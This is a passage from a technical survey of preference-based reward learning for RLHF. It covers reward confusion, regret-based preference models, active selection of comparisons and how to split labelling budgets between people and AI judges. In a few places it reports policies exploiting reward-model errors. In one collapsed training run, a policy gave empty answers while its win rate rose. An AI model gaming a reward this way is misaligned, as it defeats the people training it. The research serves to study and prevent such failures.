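Noisy labels made the policies much worse while held-out accuracy stayed high. In one set of runs, a simulated judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with a metric called EPIC, which depends on the behaviour used for the comparison. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the training behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the behaviour that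 policy training produced (0.164 against 0.130).

Hiding relevant information hurt performance most. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. The matching runs with full information succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 60% in the main experiment. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information interfered with learning the reward rather than doing the task.

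The researchers also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, using a second network to estimate how far it had strayed. Performance got worse, because the policy could exploit errors in the penalty as well.

The study's reward models were small networks trained from scratch on simulated labels, with three runs per result in the main experiment. The results prove that perfect labels and high accuracy don't guarantee a usable reward, but they provide little evidence of how often large, pretrained reward models fail in this way.

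### Reward confusion in fixed datasets

The problem is harder to correct in offline preference learning, where the recorded behaviour is fixed before reward learning starts. If no recording shows the spinning arm, nobody can add a comparison that includes it.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks built around such coincidences. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

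Across five runs of a task with a lava barrier, the ordinary method had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how many runs learned the spurious goal. The same procedure can therefore learn the right reward in some runs and the wrong one in others. Their method, which ranks recordings chosen for their information gain, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, though they describe the statistical evidence for its advantage as "not particularly strong".

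Judges can also supply information missing from the labels by giving a reason for each comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that this significantly reduces causal confusion. In the medical example, the reason "because it gets the interaction right" would show that the judge chose the answer for its accuracy, not its length, even when both favour the same answer.

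### Summed reward and regret

Developers can also learn the wrong reward by misreading what a preference means. In robotics and games, judges usually compare short clips. Christiano and colleagues, and most researchers after them, assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, this regret is

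$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given position. The chance of preferring one clip is then the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that judges will split evenly. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first.

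The choice of model also affects what we can learn from labels. The first section noted that adding a constant to every answer's score is harmless, but adding one to every step's reward can change the best policy when a task can end sooner or later. If each step earns +1 instead of −1, clips of equal length keep the same difference in summed reward, so the predicted labels don't change. However, the best policy now avoids the goal to keep collecting reward. Chance causes a similar problem. An even bet that wins 11 or loses 10 is worth taking, but one that wins 9 or loses 10 isn't. In both cases, a judge who always prefers the larger reward ranks winning above not betting and not betting above losing, so we can't tell from the labels which bet is worth taking.

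Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels covering every pair of clips are enough to determine which policies are best if the labels are based on regret. Labels based on summed reward aren't always enough.

To see which model fits people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game with rewards in dollars and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the observed choices. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Both led to near-optimal policies with about 180 preferences or more, but regret did so more often with 18 to 90. The summed-reward model had done worse than a random policy until the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons designed to improve it.

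Regret models also have a weakness, because they require judges to recognise the best course of action. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a middle position that requires judges to understand only how events unfold under the policy they are evaluating. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that assuming regret can also produce a misaligned reward when people actually judge by summed reward. Its alternative model adds the judge's estimate of future reward to the sum, and still recovers the right reward if people consider only the sum.

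For a chatbot, the two models often agree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that they agree when both clips start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the warfarin question meet these conditions if the conversation stops there. If it continues, the models can disagree again, because an answer that first asks about the user's other medicines may achieve little itself but make a better answer possible later.

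### How much damage a wrong model of people does

No model of human judgement will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much small errors in such a model can distort the inferred reward. Their learner infers the reward from what people do (demonstrations), so their results carry over to comparisons only by analogy.

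Hong and colleagues first show that, with continuous actions, for any dataset there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model of human behaviour assumes in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the actions in the dataset. For example, a person might strongly favour one precise action, but only if their reward parameter is close to zero. The action covers such a narrow range that their overall behaviour barely differs from the model. Seeing that action is then strong evidence that the parameter is near zero, but a learner using the standard model misses it. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

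Their second result bounds the damage. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one and $D$ the average KL divergence between the human's behaviour and the model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

This requires strong log-concavity, which rules out reversals such as someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla switching to vanilla when the reward for chocolate rises. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the behaviour singles out one reward. With $D = 0.1$, the bound is 0.1 when $c = 2$ and 10 when $c = 0.02$, so it guarantees little when behaviour barely responds to reward, as with a hurried judge.

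In experiments with simulated biases, and with a policy learned from ten people playing a lunar landing game, smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the learned reward. This is encouraging for efforts to improve these models. But Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward. When accuracy and length always go together, the data fit more than one reward, and even a perfect model of the judge would not separate the two.

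### Testing what a reward model has learned

Held-out comparisons usually contain the same coincidences as the training data, so a better test uses comparisons where those coincidences don't hold. On medical pairs where the accurate answer is always shorter, the word-counting reward's accuracy would fall from 95% to zero. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a test of this kind, where a model must pick the odd one out of five foods. A model trained on four fruits and one other item can succeed by preferring anything that isn't a fruit. On new categories, models trained this way often scored about 20%, no better than chance. Such a test can miss any coincidence its designers didn't think of. It also covers only the answers they collected, and a trained policy may produce very different ones.

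Researchers can test a reward model with controlled edits, changing one attribute of an example and checking how the score responds. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states the underlying principle that the reward shouldn't respond to attributes with no causal effect on quality. Padding the short warfarin answer with empty sentences shouldn't raise its score, and reversing its claim about bleeding should lower it sharply. In practice it's hard to change only one attribute, since padding may also make an answer sound more polite. Edits to ordinary examples can also miss errors that appear only in extreme cases. With the feeding robot, moving the spoon towards the mouth from the front should raise the reward, so the error showed only once the spoon was behind the head. Tien and colleagues found it by checking how the score responded to small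 changes along the path the trained policy took.

The most direct test is to train a policy with the learned reward and measure its true return. Outside simulations, people or a gold reward model must judge the results. A weak optimiser may never find a flaw in the reward, and a failed training run can make a good reward look bad. It therefore helps to check whether the learned reward also scores a known good policy too low, as Tien and colleagues did.

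Training a policy for every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers often rely on benchmark accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy at picking the one correct answer out of four correlated strongly with results under best-of-$n$ sampling. Accuracy was a less reliable guide for reinforcement learning, where performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users, the rank correlation between benchmark and outcome was only 0.26 for best-of-$n$ and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two rival benchmarks did worse. These correlations are imprecise because they come from ranking just six models.

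*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. When each was used to train a policy, the learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. The reward model used to train the policy that collapsed had more often chosen the right answer for a wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other model.

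Two models are too few to establish the cause, and another AI system, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. A model's written reason also may not be what drove its choice. Lai and colleagues have better evidence from a further experiment, where they trained reward models by giving credit only when both the choice and the reason were right. Compared with training on choices alone, this cut the share of wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 47% to 29% in their larger model, and they report consistently better policies. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by only 0.8 points, so it would hardly have distinguished the two reward models. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 and did not rise on the third benchmark.

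## Choosing which comparisons people judge

In the medical example, only 50 of the 1,000 pairs could separate a reward for accuracy from a reward for length. Developers can use active learning to look for such pairs before anyone judges them. For each candidate comparison, they calculate how much a judge's answer is likely to change the estimated reward, and they pay for labels on the comparisons that are likely to change it most.

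### Expected information gain

Suppose the developers have narrowed the reward down to two equally likely candidates, one that increases with accuracy and one that increases with length. On the warfarin pair, the accuracy reward predicts that 90% of judges will choose the short, correct answer, and the length reward predicts 10%. Before anyone answers, the developers have 1 bit of uncertainty about which reward is right. If a judge picks the short answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the accuracy reward to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits. If the judge picks the long answer, the probability of the length reward rises to 90% instead, which also leaves 0.47 bits. The comparison therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average, which is its expected information gain.

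Because mutual information is symmetric, the same number comes from looking at the answer instead of the reward:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(y\mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(y\mid Q, r)\big],$$

where $y$ is the judge's answer to comparison $Q$ and $r$ is a candidate reward. The first term is how hard the answer is to predict now. The second is how hard it would still be to predict for someone who knew the reward, because judges are noisy.

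| Comparison | Accuracy reward predicts | Length reward predicts | Uncertainty of the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warfarin pair | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Equal accuracy, equal length | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| The accurate answer is also longer | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Much more accurate, slightly longer | 99% | 60% | 0.73 bits | 0.21 bits |

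A common shortcut is to pick the comparison whose answer is most uncertain. This would rate the tie in the second row as highly as the warfarin pair, even though both rewards give each answer to the tie a 50% chance, so its label can't help distinguish them. The answer in the last row is easier to predict, but it provides some evidence about which reward is right.

When the candidate rewards disagree only slightly about the gap $\Delta$ between two answers, the gain is approximately

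$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)\ \text{nats},$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the judge chooses the first answer and the variance runs over the candidates. Picking the most uncertain answer uses only the factor $p(1-p)$. Picking the pair with the most uncertain gap uses only the variance, and can waste labels on pairs where every plausible reward predicts the same choice.

The calculation also assumes a value for the judge's attention multiplier. If the developers assume 1 but the true value is 0.1, the predictions for the warfarin pair move to about 55% and 45%, and the label provides 0.009 bits of information.

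### Ask, update, repeat

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) applies this to robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Draw many sets of weights from the current belief about the reward.
2. For each candidate comparison, work out how each set of weights predicts the judge's answer, and calculate the expected information gain from those predictions.
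3. Show the judge the comparison with the highest gain.
4. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer, rescale, and return to the first step.

Earlier work used a different score, called volume removal. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) chose the comparison whose less helpful answer would remove the most probability from the belief. With Bradley–Terry predictions, that amount is greatest when the average prediction is 50%, whatever the individual candidates predict, so two identical clips would get the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues switched to expected information gain because later work had identified failures of volume removal and found consistently better results with information gain.

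Asking one question at a time makes the judge wait while the computer recalculates, and it prevents several people from working in parallel. Asking questions in batches reduces both problems, but the ten comparisons with the highest individual scores may be nearly identical, in which case the second answer adds little to the first. Bıyık and Sadigh started from 500,000 candidate pairs, shortlisted the 200 with the most uncertain answers, and reduced these to a batch of ten. One of their methods repeatedly finds the two most similar comparisons on the shortlist and drops the less informative one. The 2024 paper uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items, and adapts it to favour informative items too.

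Choosing questions in batches takes more labels than choosing them one at a time. The 2018 paper proves that its batch method removes at least 90% as much probability as the best one-at-a-time strategy if it asks about 23 times as many questions. The factor is large because the proof assumes that nine of the ten questions in each batch provide no information. Real batches should do much better, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

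### Tracking uncertainty in a neural network

A belief over a few weights is easy to maintain, but a neural reward model has far more, and the belief must also record how errors in different weights are correlated. Even a small network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,400 parameters, so a Gaussian belief over them needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. Such a matrix is infeasible for a reward model with billions of parameters.

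Christiano and colleagues got around this by training several reward models and asking people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) points out that this approach made results worse on some tasks. Its method estimates uncertainty only in the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in the language-model experiment, and treats the layers below as fixed.

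Preference EKF, which Zhou and Biyik (2026) describe in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, lets the whole network vary, but only in a limited number of directions. The researchers first train the network on a few labelled comparisons and record how its parameters move. From this record they extract the 200 main directions of movement, the columns of a matrix $A$. Every network they consider then has parameters

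$$\theta = \theta_* + Az,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the end point of the initial training and $z$ holds just 200 numbers. The table for a belief about $z$ has 40,000 entries.

An extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates this belief after each label. It approximates the network's prediction by a straight line around the current estimate. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the belief, $p$ is the predicted chance of choosing the first clip, $g$ is its slope with respect to $z$ and $V$ is the assumed noise, the update is

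$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\Sigma g\,(y-p)}{g^\top\Sigma g+V}, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma g g^\top\Sigma}{g^\top\Sigma g+V}.$$

The filter can also widen $\Sigma$ a little before each update. If the network gave the first clip a 90% chance and the judge chooses it, $y-p$ is only 0.1 and the estimate barely changes. If the judge chooses the other clip, $y-p$ is −0.9 and the estimate changes much more. Either answer reduces the uncertainty in the directions that affected the prediction. To choose the next question, the researchers sample 100 values of $z$, turn each into a full network and calculate the expected information gain as before.

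They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, using 60 questions per task and computer-generated labels. On average, it predicted new preferences at least as well as four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and it ran about five times faster than an ensemble. Of the three rules they compared for active selection, only expected information gain did at least as well as random selection for all five methods.

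The better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour, though. Policies trained on each method's rewards performed about equally well, and close to policies trained on the true reward. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which the researchers attribute to differences between the people. It is still unknown whether a small subspace can capture what matters in a large language model. If the difference between accuracy and length lies outside the 200 directions, the belief contains no uncertainty about it, and the algorithm gives no extra weight to comparisons that would reveal it.

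### What an instance-dependent guarantee adds

Most theoretical guarantees for active preference learning are worst-case. They bound the error after a given number of labels for the hardest possible problem, and the bound is no tighter when the problem is easy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a guarantee that depends on the actual differences in reward. The goal is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, with high probability, using as few labels as possible.

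Standard methods from experimental design try to narrow the widest confidence intervals. Suppose the difference in reward for one pair lies between 1 and 5, and for another between −0.5 and 1. The first interval is wider, but all of it is above zero, so the preferred answer is already known. Zhao and Jun spend the next label on the second pair. Their simpler algorithm scores each pair by

$$D - |\hat\Delta|,$$

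where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference and $D$ is half the width of the interval. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

They work out the saving for a simple case with $d$ pairs, each depending on its own weight. All the differences are 1 except the last, which is a small $\epsilon$. A method that chooses pairs only by the width of their intervals keeps every interval equally narrow, so it gives each easy pair as many labels as the hard one needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it uses $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the algorithm above uses $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

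The general guarantee is for a more complicated algorithm, which works in rounds and drops pairs as it settles them. The guarantee's main term matches a lower bound for any method, up to logarithms and a factor that grows as the judges' choices become more lopsided. The algorithm has to repeat all the questions from its main rounds at the end, because the formula for its confidence intervals doesn't hold for questions chosen based on earlier answers. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.

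Most importantly, the guarantee counts every misranked pair equally. When two wordings of the same correct advice are nearly tied, ranking them can take hundreds of labels, even though choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. For training a policy, it may be better to use those labels on other comparisons.

### Pairs with a large expected gap

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) look for pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each write an answer. A group of small networks, trained on the labels collected so far, predicts each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picks two answers, and a large language model judges them by scoring each for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows the instruction.

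One of their rules, DRTS, draws two plausible reward functions from the current belief and pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one answer would have the highest chance of winning if the uncertainty resolved in its favour. The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise.

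| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after fine-tuning (four benchmarks) | Gain for the reward model (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain gap (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large gap, sampled (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large gap, optimistic (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
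| Large model against small model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Models did better after fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two large-gap rules than after fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The claim that one-sixth of the annotations is enough is based on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset built without active selection, which is a much smaller saving. More than half of DRTS's average advantage over random selection in fine-tuning came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI system compares answers.

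DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, makes the fine-tuning result harder to interpret. It uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This produced the largest fine-tuning gain but by far the worst reward model. So a policy can benefit from seeing good and bad answers side by side even when the labels contain no new information about what people want. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the answers. Strong and weak models also differ in accuracy, length and polish at once, so the labels can't separate the effects of these features.

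### Best-of-N pairs and the structure of a dataset

Another way to get a large gap is to generate $N$ answers, have a judge pick the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the generator. If one answer beats a fraction $F$ of the generator's output and another beats a fraction $F'$, and any single answer is rare, the learned gap between them is

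$$(N-1)\log\frac{F}{F'}.$$

If one answer is better than 90% of the output and another is better than 45%, the gap with $N=2$ is 0.69, and the model predicts that judges will prefer the better answer 67% of the time. With $N=16$, the gap is 10.4 and the prediction is above 99.99%. The order is right in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on how the developers built the dataset as well as on the answers' rank, and it doesn't measure how much people care about the difference. When the rejected answer comes from the same $N$ answers, as it usually does in practice, the formula becomes a good approximation as $N$ grows.

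A larger gap makes the order easier to learn from few labels. However, a large $N$ also concentrates the comparisons on the best answers, so middling answers are rarely compared with each other. Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called connectivity. For two reward functions, they divide the disagreement about gaps on the training comparisons by the disagreement on the comparisons that matter later. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over pairs of reward functions. It is zero if two rewards agree on every training comparison but disagree later, as the accuracy and length rewards would if the accurate answer were longer in every training pair.

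In a simulation, large $N$ was better when labels were scarce, but $N=2$ matched it at about 8,000 labels and was up to 10 percentage points better than $N=8$ at 131,000. With real language-model answers and an existing reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. With more labels, small $N$ matched large $N$ there too, but didn't beat it.

Whether this saves human effort depends on how people pick the best answer. Pukdee and colleagues count $\log_2 N$ comparisons for each winner, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $N-1$ comparisons. If people judge two answers at a time, picking the best of 16 answers 2,048 times takes 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with $N=2$. The method saves labour only if a judge can pick the best of many answers with little extra effort, which is plausible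 for images and much less so for long medical answers.

Developers can also change which answers the generator produces. The gap between two answers grows when more of the output falls between them in quality, so the right mix of answers depends on which distinction the reward model needs to learn. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers improved the reward model, but adding high-scoring ones made it substantially worse. On school mathematics, adding high-scoring answers also made the model worse, because the hard distinction was between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones.

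A Swiss tournament, the format of many chess competitions, pairs each item in each round with another that has a similar score so far. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known values and a noisy judge. Their best variant needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to recover the values more accurately than that variant did. They call their pairing rule information gain, but it maximises $p(1-p)$, the uncertainty of the answer. The rule would fail on exact ties, but it works reasonably well in a tournament, where each item has its own score and there are few comparisons to begin with, so most gaps between scores are about equally uncertain.

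The sevenfold saving may not apply to reward models, because the tournament ranks a fixed list and a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

### Active against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers, a judge labels pairs of them and the policy trains on the labelled pairs. The active rule first picks the prompts where the policy's answers vary most. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began.

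| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 30 models from 12 families | The policy in training, with up to 7 billion parameters |
| Selection rule | Large gap, predicted by a separate reward model | Varied prompts, then a large gap in the policy's implicit reward |
| Judge | One large language model | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family |
| Random baseline | Two of the 30 models' answers | Two of the policy's latest answers |
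| Measure of success | Four benchmarks, plus RewardBench 2 for reward models | Win rate against the starting model, plus seven benchmarks |
| Result | 5,000–10,000 selected pairs beat 60,000 random pairs in fine-tuning | No consistent gain, at 20.2 times the computing time per cycle |

In some of Oh and colleagues' runs, active selection was clearly worse than random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, a small Qwen model won 85% of comparisons against its starting point after random selection and 66% after active selection. Active selection did better where training tended to collapse. With a weak reward model as the judge, random selection lowered the Gemma model's benchmark scores by 12 percentage points on average, with huge differences between runs, while active selection lowered them by 0.4. A Llama model showed a similar contrast. In one collapsed run, the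 policy eventually gave empty answers to every prompt while its win rate rose above 70%. Active selection may therefore prevent some collapses, although three runs per setting are too few to show how reliably.

The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies used AI judges and Oh and colleagues saw no consistent gain with several of them. Both studies also looked for large gaps, so that doesn't explain the conflict either.

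The pool of answers is the most likely explanation. Thirty models of very different ability will usually produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, but a random pair often doesn't include one of each. Answers from a single policy are more alike, so a selection rule has less to choose from. They also show the policy's current mistakes, which makes random pairs a stronger baseline. The results of Melikidze and colleagues support this explanation, because MaxMin and DeltaQwen also did well in fine-tuning without estimating any uncertainty. Like DRTS and DeltaUCB, they choose pairs with a wide gap in quality.

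How each study measured the gap may also matter. At the start of online DPO, the policy is identical to its reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule cannot distinguish between pairs. Later, it picks pairs that the policy already separates strongly. If the judge agrees with the policy, the DPO loss is small and the label changes the policy little. Melikidze and colleagues predicted gaps with a separate model trained on the judge's labels, so a pair could have a large predicted gap that the policy had not yet learned.

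Researchers could separate these explanations by applying DRTS to answers from a single policy, or by applying Oh and colleagues' rule to the pool of 30 models. Neither paper reports such a test. They would also need to repeat the comparison with human judges, since neither study used any. Active selection added three minutes of computing per cycle in Oh and colleagues' experiments, which would matter little if it saved a pharmacist an hour of work.

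## Dividing a labelling budget between people, AI judges and kinds of feedback

A team that has chosen its comparisons must still decide who should judge them, how many times to have each one judged, and whether to ask for another kind of feedback instead. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate that each human-judged pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, so $10,000 would buy roughly 14,000 to 100,000 pairs. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week, so 100,000 pairs would take them 33 to 50 weeks. Some annotators were unpaid co-authors, so a team that pays everyone may spend more per pair.

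### Repeated votes or new pairs

Suppose judges are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If three of them vote on the same pair, the majority is right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3$, or 78%. The same three votes could have covered three pairs, so gaining this accuracy on one pair leaves two others unjudged.

Spreading the votes across separate pairs gives more information than collecting them on one pair. One vote carries 0.12 bits about which answer is better, so votes on three separate pairs carry 0.36 bits. Three votes on one pair carry 0.31 bits if the reward model trains on the full count and 0.25 bits if it trains on only the majority. A 2–1 split gives no more information than a single vote, because two of the votes cancel out.

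Repeated votes make more sense when useful pairs are scarce. A second opinion on one of the 50 medical pairs that separate accuracy from length may be worth more than a label on one of the other 950. Repeated votes also show how much judges disagree, and Kaufmann and colleagues used that information to improve reward models.

Better judging can help more than either option. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a reward model started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and strong language models. Each group judged different pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the extra tools is the clearest.

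Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study labels that cost almost nothing: the choices users make when a chatbot shows them two answers. Users know what they wanted, but some click at random. Cai and Li have two different models write the answers and assume that a user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

$$\tfrac12 + a\,(\mu - \tfrac12),$$

where $\mu$ is how often an attentive user would pick it and $a$ is the user's attentiveness, between 0 and 1. If $\mu = 0.7$, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. The method estimates $a$ from each user's past choices and drops the labels of careless users, which they report improved the models trained on the remaining labels.

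The choices alone can't separate attentiveness from the gap between the models. An attentiveness of 1 with $\mu = 0.6$ and an attentiveness of 0.2 with $\mu = 1$ both give 60%. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few tens of expert labels, but with 50 labels the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The filter can also give wrong results when taste affects the choices. A careful user who likes short answers may often pick the weaker model and lose their vote, while someone who always clicks the longer answer may look attentive.

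### Sending the doubtful labels to people

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns which comparisons to send to people and which to AI judges. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) selects comparisons for people by looking for AI labels that a reward model fits poorly.

1. A language model labels every pair, following written instructions.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and calculate how far it scores each labelled winner above the loser.
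3. Pairs with a large positive gap keep their labels. Pairs with a strongly negative gap get the opposite label without a human check.
4. People judge pairs from the edge of the strongly negative group upwards, where the AI labels are still often wrong.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, then repeat the process.

Xu and colleagues report that 6–7% of the human effort was enough to match the quality of full human labelling on two preference datasets. Models trained on the mixed labels outperformed those trained on human labels alone.

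However, this procedure finds labels that conflict with the AI judge's usual pattern, so it can miss errors that follow the pattern. Suppose the AI judge favours longer answers. A reward model trained on its labels will too, so if the judge picks the long warfarin answer, the gap will be large and positive and nobody will review the pair. If the judge gets that pair right, the procedure may reverse the correct label. People also check a small sample of the pairs with large positive gaps, but in the medical example this check would probably miss a bias towards length.

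### A small verified set that guides the rest

Liu and colleagues used people and AI judges together on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main reward models on the 26 million that remained after curation.

In the first stage, people verified a set of pairs using the full tools described above. The team trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the verified pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer if the model was more confident. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

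The second stage involved no people. One filter kept a pair only if its original label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified pairs, and also with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set did not improve the model, while adding curated pairs steadily raised its scores. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate test of the first round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people. Giving the AI judges similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points over AI filtering without them. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, about 2% of the final 26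 million.

The paper suggests planning a budget by adding up three costs, with illustrative prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatically filtering a pair. Its example plan exceeds its $50,000 budget, because 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels use the full amount and the plan also includes filtering several million pairs. Reducing the guided labels to 200,000 would leave enough money to filter 1.5 million pairs. No experiment varied these proportions, so the method is useful for estimating what a split would cost but doesn't identify the best one.

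### True labels and preferences

Sometimes a judge can give a true label instead of a preference, at a higher price. Suppose a health service wants to know the average accuracy, out of 10, of a chatbot's answers. Two AI models each guess a score for every answer for free. A pharmacist charges $1 to say which guess is closer and $10 to work out the true score. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, which divides the budget between comparisons and true scores to minimise the variance of the estimated average.

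For a simple average, with the purchases spread at random, their formulas give a variance of

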